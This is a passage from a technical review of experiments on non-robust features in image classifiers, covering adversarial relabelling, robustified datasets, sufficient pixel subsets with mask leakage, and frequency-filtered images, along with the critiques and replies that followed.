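Even when target labels are chosen at random, a robust feature can end up weakly correlated with them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If a perturbation can shift this feature by at most 0.1, the feature is robust, because no such shift can turn a cat's value into a dog's. With random labels, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats, whose values rise to 1.1, and half show dogs, whose values rise to −0.9, so the average is 0.1. For images labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. A classifier that picks up this faint correlation and gives the feature a positive weight will get every ordinary image right. The dataset would then contain a recognisable feature that helps predict the labels, although it was supposed to contain none.

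With fixed targets, all the cats are labeled "dog" and have a robust feature value of 0.9, while the dogs are labeled "cat" and have a value of −0.9. A classifier trained on these images gives this feature a negative weight, so the feature favors the wrong class on every ordinary image. Robust features can therefore only lower accuracy, and any remaining accuracy must come from non-robust features.

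Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated the size of the loophole on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a new linear classifier on only ten features, all taken from a robust linear classifier. A calculation can certify that small changes to an image do not reverse these features. The new classifier labeled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly after training on the random-target images, and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target images.

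Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet. The correct total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so leaked robust features could account for about a quarter of the gain over guessing. They might account for more, because a neural network can combine features in ways that a linear classifier cannot. Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was one of their main reasons for creating the fixed-target set, on which Goh found no leakage.

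The fixed-target set can also show whether a network relies more on the perturbations or on visible content. Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against the true labels of the test images and against labels moved one place down the list. It gave the true label for 43.7% of the images and the shifted label, which follows visible content, for 16.2%. As a control, they repeated the procedure with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network, which small changes seldom fool. A network trained on the resulting images gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. The effect therefore requires perturbations from a network that responds to non-robust features, since altering and relabelling the images is not enough to produce it.

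*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs mixtures of useful robust features and useless fragile ones to expose the gap in the definition. The fixed-target result also rules out these mixtures as an explanation. Engstrom and colleagues explain that perturbing such a mixture would flip only its useless part, so the new network would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

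### Robustified images

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the opposite, removing non-robust features from a training set and keeping the rest. They used an adversarially trained network, which converts each image into an embedding just before its final classification step. To make a new version of a cat picture, they started from another training picture chosen at random, perhaps a horse. They adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to bring its embedding as close as possible to the cat's, and labelled the result "cat". Because the starting picture is random, anything left over from it does not predict the label, so the only useful features should be those that the robust network measures.

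They trained a new network on these "robustified" images with standard training. For comparison, they built a second set in the same way but matched the embeddings of a standard network. Its images mostly look like the random pictures they started from. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's ordinary test images, without an attack and under attacks limited to total changes of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
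|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on robustified images gave the new network considerable resistance to attack, although it never saw an attack during training. The vulnerability of standard networks therefore depends partly on the data and is not just a flaw in the training procedure. The researchers got similar results when the new network had a different design from the original, so the images did not just encode one network's parameters.

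The last two rows also show why accuracy from a single kind of feature does not measure how much a network relies on that kind. Training on either set alone gives an accuracy above 85%. The two figures add up to far more than 100%, so much of the information about the class must be available in both sets. The set matched to a standard network may also contain some robust features, since standard networks use both robust and non-robust features.

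Later work has weakened the claim about robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested such networks with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is harder to resist than projected gradient descent alone. When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255, one network's accuracy was 14.35% under projected gradient descent and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Networks that learned from robustified images without labels did worse, with accuracy as low as 0.23%.

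Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a similar gap and looked for its cause. Under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 3/255, a network trained on robustified images was 42.2% accurate, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. They then repeated the robustification procedure, this time matching the embeddings of the network trained on robustified images. The new images mostly resembled their random starting images, as happens with a standard network. The network apparently relied on non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust model. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones. If so, no dataset can contain robust features without non-robust ones, and the robustified images isolated robust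 features less cleanly than the original experimenters assumed.

### Perturbations that transfer and perturbations that do not

A perturbation computed against one network often fools other networks too, including some with a different design. Non-robust features could explain this. If independently trained networks learn many of the same fragile signals, changing those signals will affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers. The designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary photographs after this training were also more easily fooled by perturbations computed against the ResNet-50. This pattern is consistent with shared features, though five designs are a small sample.

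Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to create perturbations that fool one network without containing any useful feature. The method trains ten extra networks on the same task and searches for a change that minimises

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the ten other networks' answers correct. Nakkiran then tested these perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-target experiment with them. All the networks had the same 18-layer design.

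| Limit and type of perturbation | Fools attacked network | Fools fresh network | True-label accuracy after relabelling | Shifted-label accuracy after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per value, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| 2.5 in total, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| 2.5 in total, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

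Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the network they were made to attack almost every time, but they rarely fooled a newly trained one. A network trained on the relabelled images learned from their visible content rather than from the perturbations. So an adversarial perturbation need not carry a signal that helps with classification.

In the fixed-target version of this test, the second term in Nakkiran's formula may strengthen features of the true class, which then appear in the training set under the wrong label. The new network would learn wrong associations from them, which could help explain why its accuracy falls so far below the 10% expected from guessing. Random targets avoid most of this problem because the assigned label has no relation to the true class. When Crawford and colleagues used Nakkiran's method with random targets, accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.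 This is stronger evidence that Nakkiran's perturbations contained almost nothing useful.

Nakkiran also built a toy dataset with no fragile signal to learn. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability in this case came from memorising wrong labels.

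Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features. Their thesis holds as long as some do, because those would remain even if every other cause were fixed. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, because the ones that did not transfer to other networks were also the ones a new network could not learn from.

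In the ordinary rows of Nakkiran's table, with a limit of 8/255 per value, the new network followed visible content more often than the perturbations, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues reported. Fixed-target accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.7% in the original experiment, 33.4% in the replication by Crawford and colleagues, 33.2% and 23.7% in Nakkiran's, and 21.9% in one by Springer and colleagues. All are well above guessing, but the size of the effect, and which signal the network follows when the two conflict, vary with the attack and training recipe.

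### Learning from another network's mistakes

The target labels in these experiments are the classes that the original network predicts for the perturbed images. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the new network may therefore be learning to imitate the original one. Distillation is the deliberate version of this, in which researchers usually train a small network on the outputs of a larger one.

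Wallace showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images even without adversarial perturbations. Wallace first trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it a test accuracy of 63.1%. This network then labelled all 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 that it labelled incorrectly. A new network trained only on these unaltered images and their incorrect labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

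Wallace also trained a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark, and used it to label pictures of clothing as digits. A dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing with these labels correctly read 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Adjusting the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits raised accuracy to 94.5%.

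In reply, Engstrom and colleagues note that their effect appears even when the new network has a different design, so it cannot be copying parameters and must be learning features from the original network. They suggest the same thing happens in Wallace's experiments. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and mislabel a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on many such errors learns to associate green with frogs too, and this association is correct often enough to help it classify ordinary photographs. On this view, copying features works only because the original network's features are useful.

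One of Wallace's examples, a set of 32 points in a plane with random labels, does not fit this reply neatly. Because the labels are random, there is no general rule to learn, and a small network memorised all 32. A new network, trained only on perturbed points that the first had misclassified, gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points. Imitation can thus recover some of what a network has memorised. A few dozen points can determine a boundary in a plane, but Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the same holds for large networks on images. They cite other researchers' failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise.

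Nakkiran's results are the best test of the two readings. Every label in that experiment also matched the attacked network's prediction, so simple imitation should have worked, yet the new network learned almost nothing useful about ordinary images. Matching the original network's predictions is therefore not enough, and the perturbations must also contain features that other networks can learn. Wallace's results are still a reason for caution, because they show that a training set can look entirely mislabelled while ordinary, visible features such as a green background carry the information. Only the fixed-target version, where visible features point to the wrong class, makes that explanation unlikely.

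### Small parts of recognisable patterns

The fixed-target experiment shows that a small change can reverse the useful signals, but not that these signals are unrelated to what people see. Springer and colleagues designed a test of whether some of the signals are small parts of recognisable patterns or all of them are accidents of the dataset.

The researchers trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features were useful, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should be useful. If the non-robust features responded to something unrelated to recognisable patterns, they would not help on the robustified images. A network trained with fixed targets should then score below chance, because it had learned to associate visible content with the wrong classes. If the features instead responded to small parts of recognisable patterns, they might survive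 robustification and raise the score.

Springer and colleagues made several robustified test sets, using robust networks trained against attacks with total limits from 1/16 to 1. On the CIFAR-10 sets, the fixed-target network scored 11.1% to 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet-9, a reduced version of ImageNet with nine animal classes, it scored 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing if the classes are equally common. Networks trained with random targets scored higher, at 21.4% to 23.4% on CIFAR-10 and 24.3% to 31.4% on ImageNet-9, but leaked robust features may have contributed.

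The CIFAR-10 margins are small. The test sets made with weakly robust networks also provide little evidence, because these networks still respond to fairly fragile features, which the procedure copies into the images. The scores at the largest limit, 13.2% on CIFAR-10 and 23.7% on ImageNet-9, are more informative. They support the claim that some non-robust features respond to parts of recognisable patterns, but they are not enough to estimate how many do.

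The same study complicates the explanation of transfer, because standard networks seem to have more in common with slightly robust networks than with one another. Springer and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10 images matched to the embeddings of other networks. It scored 58.3% when the other network was also standard, 79.9% when it was slightly robust (a training limit of 1/16) and 56.3% when it was strongly robust (a limit of 1).

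Attacks showed a similar pattern. Perturbations made on a standard network to produce a particular wrong class mostly failed against networks of other designs, while those made on a slightly robust network succeeded far more often. Nakkiran's high transfer rates for ordinary perturbations do not contradict this, because they concern newly trained copies of the same design. The features that different designs share may therefore be those of intermediate robustness, while the most fragile ones may be more specific to each design.

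### Training without labels

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should count as features. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a chosen label. Such a pattern predicts the label very well but contains no information about the subject of the image. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn from images in other ways.

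They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains it to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training to remove added noise. After each kind of training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings, this time with labels, and measured how well it worked on ordinary test images. Their measure of usefulness is

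accuracy after learning from the modified images ÷ accuracy after learning from ordinary images

They report the lowest value across the four methods for each type of feature. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.791 for robustified images and 0.307 for images matched to a standard supervised network. The latter scored 0.433 with contrastive learning alone. Guessing would score a little above 0.1 on this scale, so the non-robust features were still somewhat useful, but much less so than in supervised training, where Ilyas and colleagues had found the two kinds of image almost equally good.

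How well adversarial perturbations transferred also depended on the training method. Perturbations computed from one supervised network transferred well to supervised networks of two other designs, but transfer was poor between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared a design.

The images themselves partly explain this result. In the non-robust set, the visible content comes from a random starting point unrelated to the label. Training a network to fill in patches or remove noise does not favor the faint signal that matches the label over the much stronger patterns around it, whereas training on labels does. The experiment shows that these signals are of little use for describing images in general, but it does not show that they fail to predict classes. Their usefulness in supervised training is what matters for explaining the accuracy of a classifier trained on labels.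 The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect, because an attacker has to plant a backdoor, while non-robust features occur in unaltered photographs.

### Separating features from "adversarial bugs"

Nakkiran's perturbations came from a search designed to avoid useful features. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks produce similar perturbations. They call a perturbation an "adversarial bug" if it fools one particular network without adding or removing any predictive feature of the data.

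To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks with the same design and procedure as the attacked one but different random starting parameters. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities for the original image, did the same for the perturbed image, and measured the distance between the two averages. They then divided this distance by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. If a perturbation makes the attacked network classify a cat as a deer, a score near 1 means that the other networks' outputs change as much as they usually differ between cats and deer, while a score near 0 means that their outputs barely change and the perturbation is a bug.

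A separate check supported this interpretation. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images, as they had done with ordinary images during training. Of the ordinary perturbations, 95.1% kept their effect. Of those made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% still produced the target class, and the attacked network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of the images.

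The table shows the share of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column covers networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters shift slightly.

| Limit per pixel value | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
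| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, most of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while almost all of the stronger ones changed features that the other networks shared. Bugs also exist at larger limits, and Nakkiran's method found them for nearly every image at 8/255. But an ordinary attack tends to find shared features first when its limit is large enough to reach them.

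Sharpness-aware minimisation greatly reduced the share of bugs without making the features more robust. Crawford and colleagues found that altering shared features took an average total change of 0.38 in both standard networks and those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, but 1.61 in adversarially trained ones.

The score rests on the assumption that a useful feature will appear in all or most networks of the same design. A signal that helps on new images but appears in only one trained network would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum, so the threshold of 0.10 is a convenience. The average of 0.38 still helps explain the original experiment. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a total change of 0.5, which was probably enough to alter shared features in most of their images and so give the new network something to learn.

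## Removing pixels, frequencies and textures

The perturbation experiments altered only details that people overlook. In deletion experiments, researchers instead remove most of what a person would use to recognise the subject of a picture, then check whether a classifier can still identify it.

As with the filtered music recordings, accuracy on altered test images may drop partly because they differ from the images the network was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a new network on images altered in the same way, but its accuracy shows only how much information about the label survived the deletion, not whether the original network used that information.

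### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that are enough, on their own, to keep a network confident. A sufficient input subset is a set of pixels S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the dataset's average colour, f is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicted for the full image, and τ is a chosen threshold. For CIFAR-10 images, the search has four steps:

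1. Hide each pixel of the image in turn and record the network's confidence each time.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose removal leaves the confidence highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the whole image is blank, and keep a list of the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence reaches τ.

The search never reverses a deletion, so a smaller sufficient subset may exist. It needs about 525,000 network evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion.

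For ImageNet, the researchers therefore use a faster search based on gradients. One gradient calculation estimates how the network's confidence would change if each pixel faded slightly. They hide the 100 pixels whose fading should raise the confidence most, or lower it least, then recalculate and repeat for about 900 rounds per image. They then restore pixels in the same blocks of 100 until the confidence reaches τ. The final subset always meets the threshold, because they check it with the network, but it may be larger than one from the slower search.

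At a 99% confidence threshold, the subsets for three network designs averaged only 22 to 26 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. On ImageNet, at a 90% threshold, they averaged 9.1% of the image, ranging from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Most of the subsets look like scattered coloured dots. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a network classifies an image confidently from parts that contain nothing meaningful to people.

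### Training on the selected pixels

Neural networks are often overconfident, so a high probability for a few dots might be a quirk of one network. To test whether the dots help classify new images, Carter and colleagues ran the search on every training and test image. They kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest on CIFAR-10 (51 pixels) and the top 10% on ImageNet, and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on only these images and, as a control, trained others on images with randomly chosen pixels kept. The table gives the accuracy of the new networks, and of networks trained on full images, on test images with the same kind of deletion.

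| Network and share of pixels kept | Full images | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels | Full-image network, selected pixels | Full-image network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
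| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 45.1% | 0.3% |

A new ResNet20 trained on the selected 5% of pixels did as well as one trained on whole pictures. Four people who looked at 100 such CIFAR-10 images got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people on full images. They reached 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half. The comparison is not quite even, because the new networks learned from a whole training set of masked pictures, while the people saw no labelled examples beforehand. Still, 19.2% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the researchers suspect that much of the margin over guessing comes from colour, since a patch of blue suggests a bird, a ship or an aeroplane.

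Carter and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks contain statistical signals that people cannot see but that are enough for high accuracy. This is less striking for ImageNet, where a newly trained Inception v3 reached 64.5% in a control using random pixels, only seven points less than with selected ones. A random tenth of a large photograph is still almost 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a whole 95-by-95 image, so a person might well recognise the subject, but Carter and colleagues tested people only on CIFAR-10.

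### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

The search uses the whole picture to select the few pixels it keeps. Even if the network recognised a cat by its ears, the pattern of those pixels could depend on the prediction "cat", and a new network could learn to predict "cat" from that pattern.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple example. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a sensible method masks the pixels of the object. The object has gone, but the hole is on the left or on the right, and a new network can get every answer from the hole. They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

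I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask (the list of hidden positions) and x′ is the masked image. The left side is the information about the class that a new network can use. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, the second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask adds once the masked image is known. If every hidden pixel has the same fill colour, the masked image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class.

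Rong and colleagues measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 with masks from several attribution methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on the black and white masks alone, without the photographs. For one method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Carter and colleagues produced their masks with a different method, so the figure cannot be applied to their experiment. But they also used a single fill value, and there are roughly 10^87 ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels, far more than are needed to encode one of ten labels.

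*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) examines a more extreme case, a method that trains two networks together. The first receives a handwritten digit and selects a single pixel to reveal, and the second must name the digit from that pixel. The pair reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit, so the pixel's position must encode the answer, with one position for "3" and another for "7". The selection can also leave out the most important input. If one input determines which others are relevant, the first network can use it to choose among them without revealing it.

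By contrast, Carter and colleagues did not train their search to pass information to a second network, so any leakage would be a by-product. They also had the search preserve the network's own prediction without using the true label, so that the masks would not add information about the correct class to misclassified test images. The masks can still reveal the network's prediction, however, which matches the true label for about 92% to 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

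If the masks do leak predictions, a new network's accuracy should depend mainly on which network guided the search. Carter and colleagues published the figures needed to check this, because they also trained each network design on subsets selected using the other designs.

| Source of the training and test pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
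| Selected with ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Selected with VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Full images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy varies between rows much more than within them. On full images, ResNet18 beats ResNet20 by almost three points, but on any one set of selected pixels the two are nearly equal. ResNet20 does better with the 5% of pixels selected with ResNet18 than with full images. Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the subsets contain valid signals that do not depend on the network's design. The pattern also fits leakage, which more easily explains how deleting 95% of an image could improve ResNet20's accuracy. The selected pixels would give ResNet20 access to the prediction of a better network. This would be a form of the imitation that Wallace described for mislabelled images.

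The ImageNet results hint at something similar. A new Inception v3's single best guess was more accurate with selected pixels than with random ones. But its top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses, was slightly higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%). One would expect this if the selection favours one prediction at the expense of the alternatives.

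Neither pattern proves how much of the accuracy comes from leakage. A test proposed by Jethani and colleagues could help. They train an evaluator on images with pixels removed at random, so the mask carries no information about the class, and then show it the selected pixels. Rong and colleagues instead disguise the mask by replacing each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes filled pixels much harder to tell from original ones. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by deleting the most important pixels first and then by deleting the least important first. With a fixed fill colour, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), but with the disguised fill they broadly agreed (0.61). Researchers still correct for leakage this way, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). *Benchmarking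 the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids leakage by choosing masks independently of the image and its label, and shows that even masks that follow object outlines could leak the class.

Random subsets meet that condition, so the 50.3% accuracy that ResNet20 reached with 51 random pixels is the safest figure in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It shows that a few scattered pixels carry a good deal of information about the class. That information may still be semantic, because random pixels preserve the colours of a scene and their rough arrangement, which people also use.

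### Subsets that work for only one network

Other networks classify the selected subsets much less accurately unless they are retrained. One ResNet18 classified its own CIFAR-10 subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same pixels, a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from different random starting parameters, reached 25.8%, a ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 reached 27.5%.

Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns in the data predict the labels and that each network learns its own selection of them. But the search also resembles an adversarial attack, because it tries hundreds of thousands of variants of an image and keeps those that make one network confident, although it can only blank out pixels. In their work on perturbations, Crawford and colleagues classed an effect as a bug, rather than a feature of the data, if other copies of the network did not share it. By that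 standard, much of what makes a network confident in a subset is specific to that network, though 25.8% is still well above guessing.

The full-image networks did no better than chance on random subsets of pixels, so they had not learned to classify sparse dots in general. Their 92% to 95% accuracy on selected dots is therefore weak evidence of how they process a complete photograph, which includes all the other pixels.

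Averaging the outputs of several networks and using input dropout both produced larger sufficient subsets. Input dropout blanks a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. It lowered ResNet20's accuracy from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary images but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on corrupted ones. Carter and colleagues count larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people recognise more when they see more pixels. They also found that correctly classified images had larger subsets than misclassified ones. But subset size is only an indirect measure, since a larger set of pixels can be just as meaningless to people as a smaller one.

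### Backgrounds that people recognise

Some of the ImageNet pixel subsets are meaningful to people. For a pizza, the pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table around it. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, the sky. A person can see why bamboo suggests a panda, even though a classifier that relies on it may have learned a shortcut.

Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the selected pixels clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But they used only the gradient search on ImageNet, so part of the clustering may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search tended to select pixels near the edges of pictures, while the slower search mostly did not. The slower search did produce a cluster along the bottom border for ResNet20, but this shifted towards the centre when they broke ties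 between pixels at random.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measured more directly how much backgrounds reveal. The researchers cut the labelled object out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used image-editing software, under human supervision, to fill the gap with plausible scenery. Filling the gap matters because the shape of a hole can reveal what was removed. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that blacking out the object lowered accuracy less for classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks.

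Six representative networks identified the missing object's class from the filled backgrounds 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The best of 35 networks reached a top-5 accuracy of about 40%. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance. When the object was shown on a plain or noisy background, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Context can also mislead the networks, since accuracy on objects pasted into other scenes was about 9 to 19 points lower in the least related scenes than in the most closely related ones.

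So ordinary scenery carries some information about the class, but much less than a network appears to get from selected pixels. Inception v3 was 73.9% accurate on its selected tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet picture. The two studies used different networks and images, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is wide. Recognisable scenery alone probably cannot explain the accuracy on selected pixels. Those pixels may include part of the object or signals that people miss, or the selection itself may reveal the class.

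### How a frequency filter works

Researchers can also remove a band of frequencies from the whole image. They apply the same filter to every image, so the choice of what to remove cannot reveal the class the way a separate mask for each image can.

The method uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture is a grid of 32 by 32 brightness values. The transform turns these 1,024 values into 1,024 coefficients, which record how strongly each wave is present and where its crests fall. The coefficients form another 32 by 32 grid, in which the centre represents the average brightness and positions farther out represent waves with finer stripes. Eleven places from the centre, the stripes repeat eleven times across the picture, so each cycle is about three pixels wide.

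A low-pass filter keeps the coarse waves and removes the fine ones. It multiplies the grid of coefficients by a mask:

M[i, j] = 1 if (i, j) lies within a distance r of the centre, and 0 otherwise

The inverse transform then converts the result back into a picture. With r = 11, the mask keeps 377 of the 1,024 coefficients. Most of a photograph's energy is in the coarse waves, so a filtered picture can lose nearly two thirds of its coefficients and still be easy to recognise, with some blur and faint ripples. A high-pass filter keeps the fine waves and removes the coarse ones.

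### What networks do without fine or coarse detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two extra versions of CIFAR-10 to change the statistics of the images without changing what people recognise in them. For one, they applied the low-pass mask with r = 11. For the other, they picked about a tenth of the coefficients at random and deleted the same ones from every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each of the three versions and tested each network on all three. The last row of the table shows a network trained on all the versions together.

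| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The 200-layer network trained on ordinary images lost 18 points of accuracy when the fine detail was removed. A network trained without fine detail scored 92.9% on the same filtered images, so the loss was not due to missing information. A 92-layer network trained on ordinary images lost 20 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the 200-layer network lost only 6.4 points, even though a much smaller mask removed far more of the detail.

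Jo and Bengio conclude that these networks tend to learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. The results show only that accuracy depends on the test images having the same frequency content as the training images. The network could have recognised a cat's ears by sharp edges that the filter softened. Jo and Bengio also didn't measure how well people recognise the filtered pictures, relying instead on readers to judge the printed examples. Training on all three versions shrank the gap to less than two points. They suspect that this taught the network a superficial tolerance for varied statistics rather than any concepts, but the accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation.

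Stronger filters reduce accuracy more. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), a standard network scored 18.6% on CIFAR-10 images after a filter with a radius of 5 had removed the fine detail. A network whose training had encouraged it to respond to low frequencies scored 78.3% on the same images. The filtered images therefore still held a lot of useful information that the standard network either had not learned to use or could not use without the fine detail.

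None of this shows that fine detail alone can identify a class, but it apparently can for eight CIFAR-10 pictures in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019). A network classified each picture correctly, both in its original form and when only the fine waves remained, which people can barely see. It misclassified the version with only the coarse waves, which looks almost identical to the original. The researchers chose these pictures to illustrate the point, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

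Wang and colleagues also trained new networks on only the coarse or only the fine waves and tested them on ordinary images. Networks trained on the coarse waves scored 61.7% with a filter radius of 4, rising to 77.1% with a radius of 16. Networks trained on the fine waves scored 20.0% with a radius of 4, which removes only the coarsest waves, and between 9.2% and 12.8% with larger radii, about the level of guessing. These networks still fitted at least 93.8% of their training images.

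That result doesn't rule out useful fine detail, because the ordinary test images contained strong coarse waves that these networks had never seen, and these could have swamped any signal in the fine ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, one network reached about 50% accuracy from fine detail so faint that the pictures looked nearly blank. Another exceeded 30% on images filtered until only blobs of colour remained. Guessing would give 0.1%.

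This is good evidence that ImageNet contains predictive signals that people do not notice, just as the filtered X-rays contained signals of race. But a signal can be hard to see because it is weak, not meaningless. Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make the fine detail visible at all. High-pass filters generally preserve edges, so with enough contrast some of these pictures may show the outline of a recognisable object. The experiment does not show how much of the 50% depends on such outlines.

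### Texture and shape

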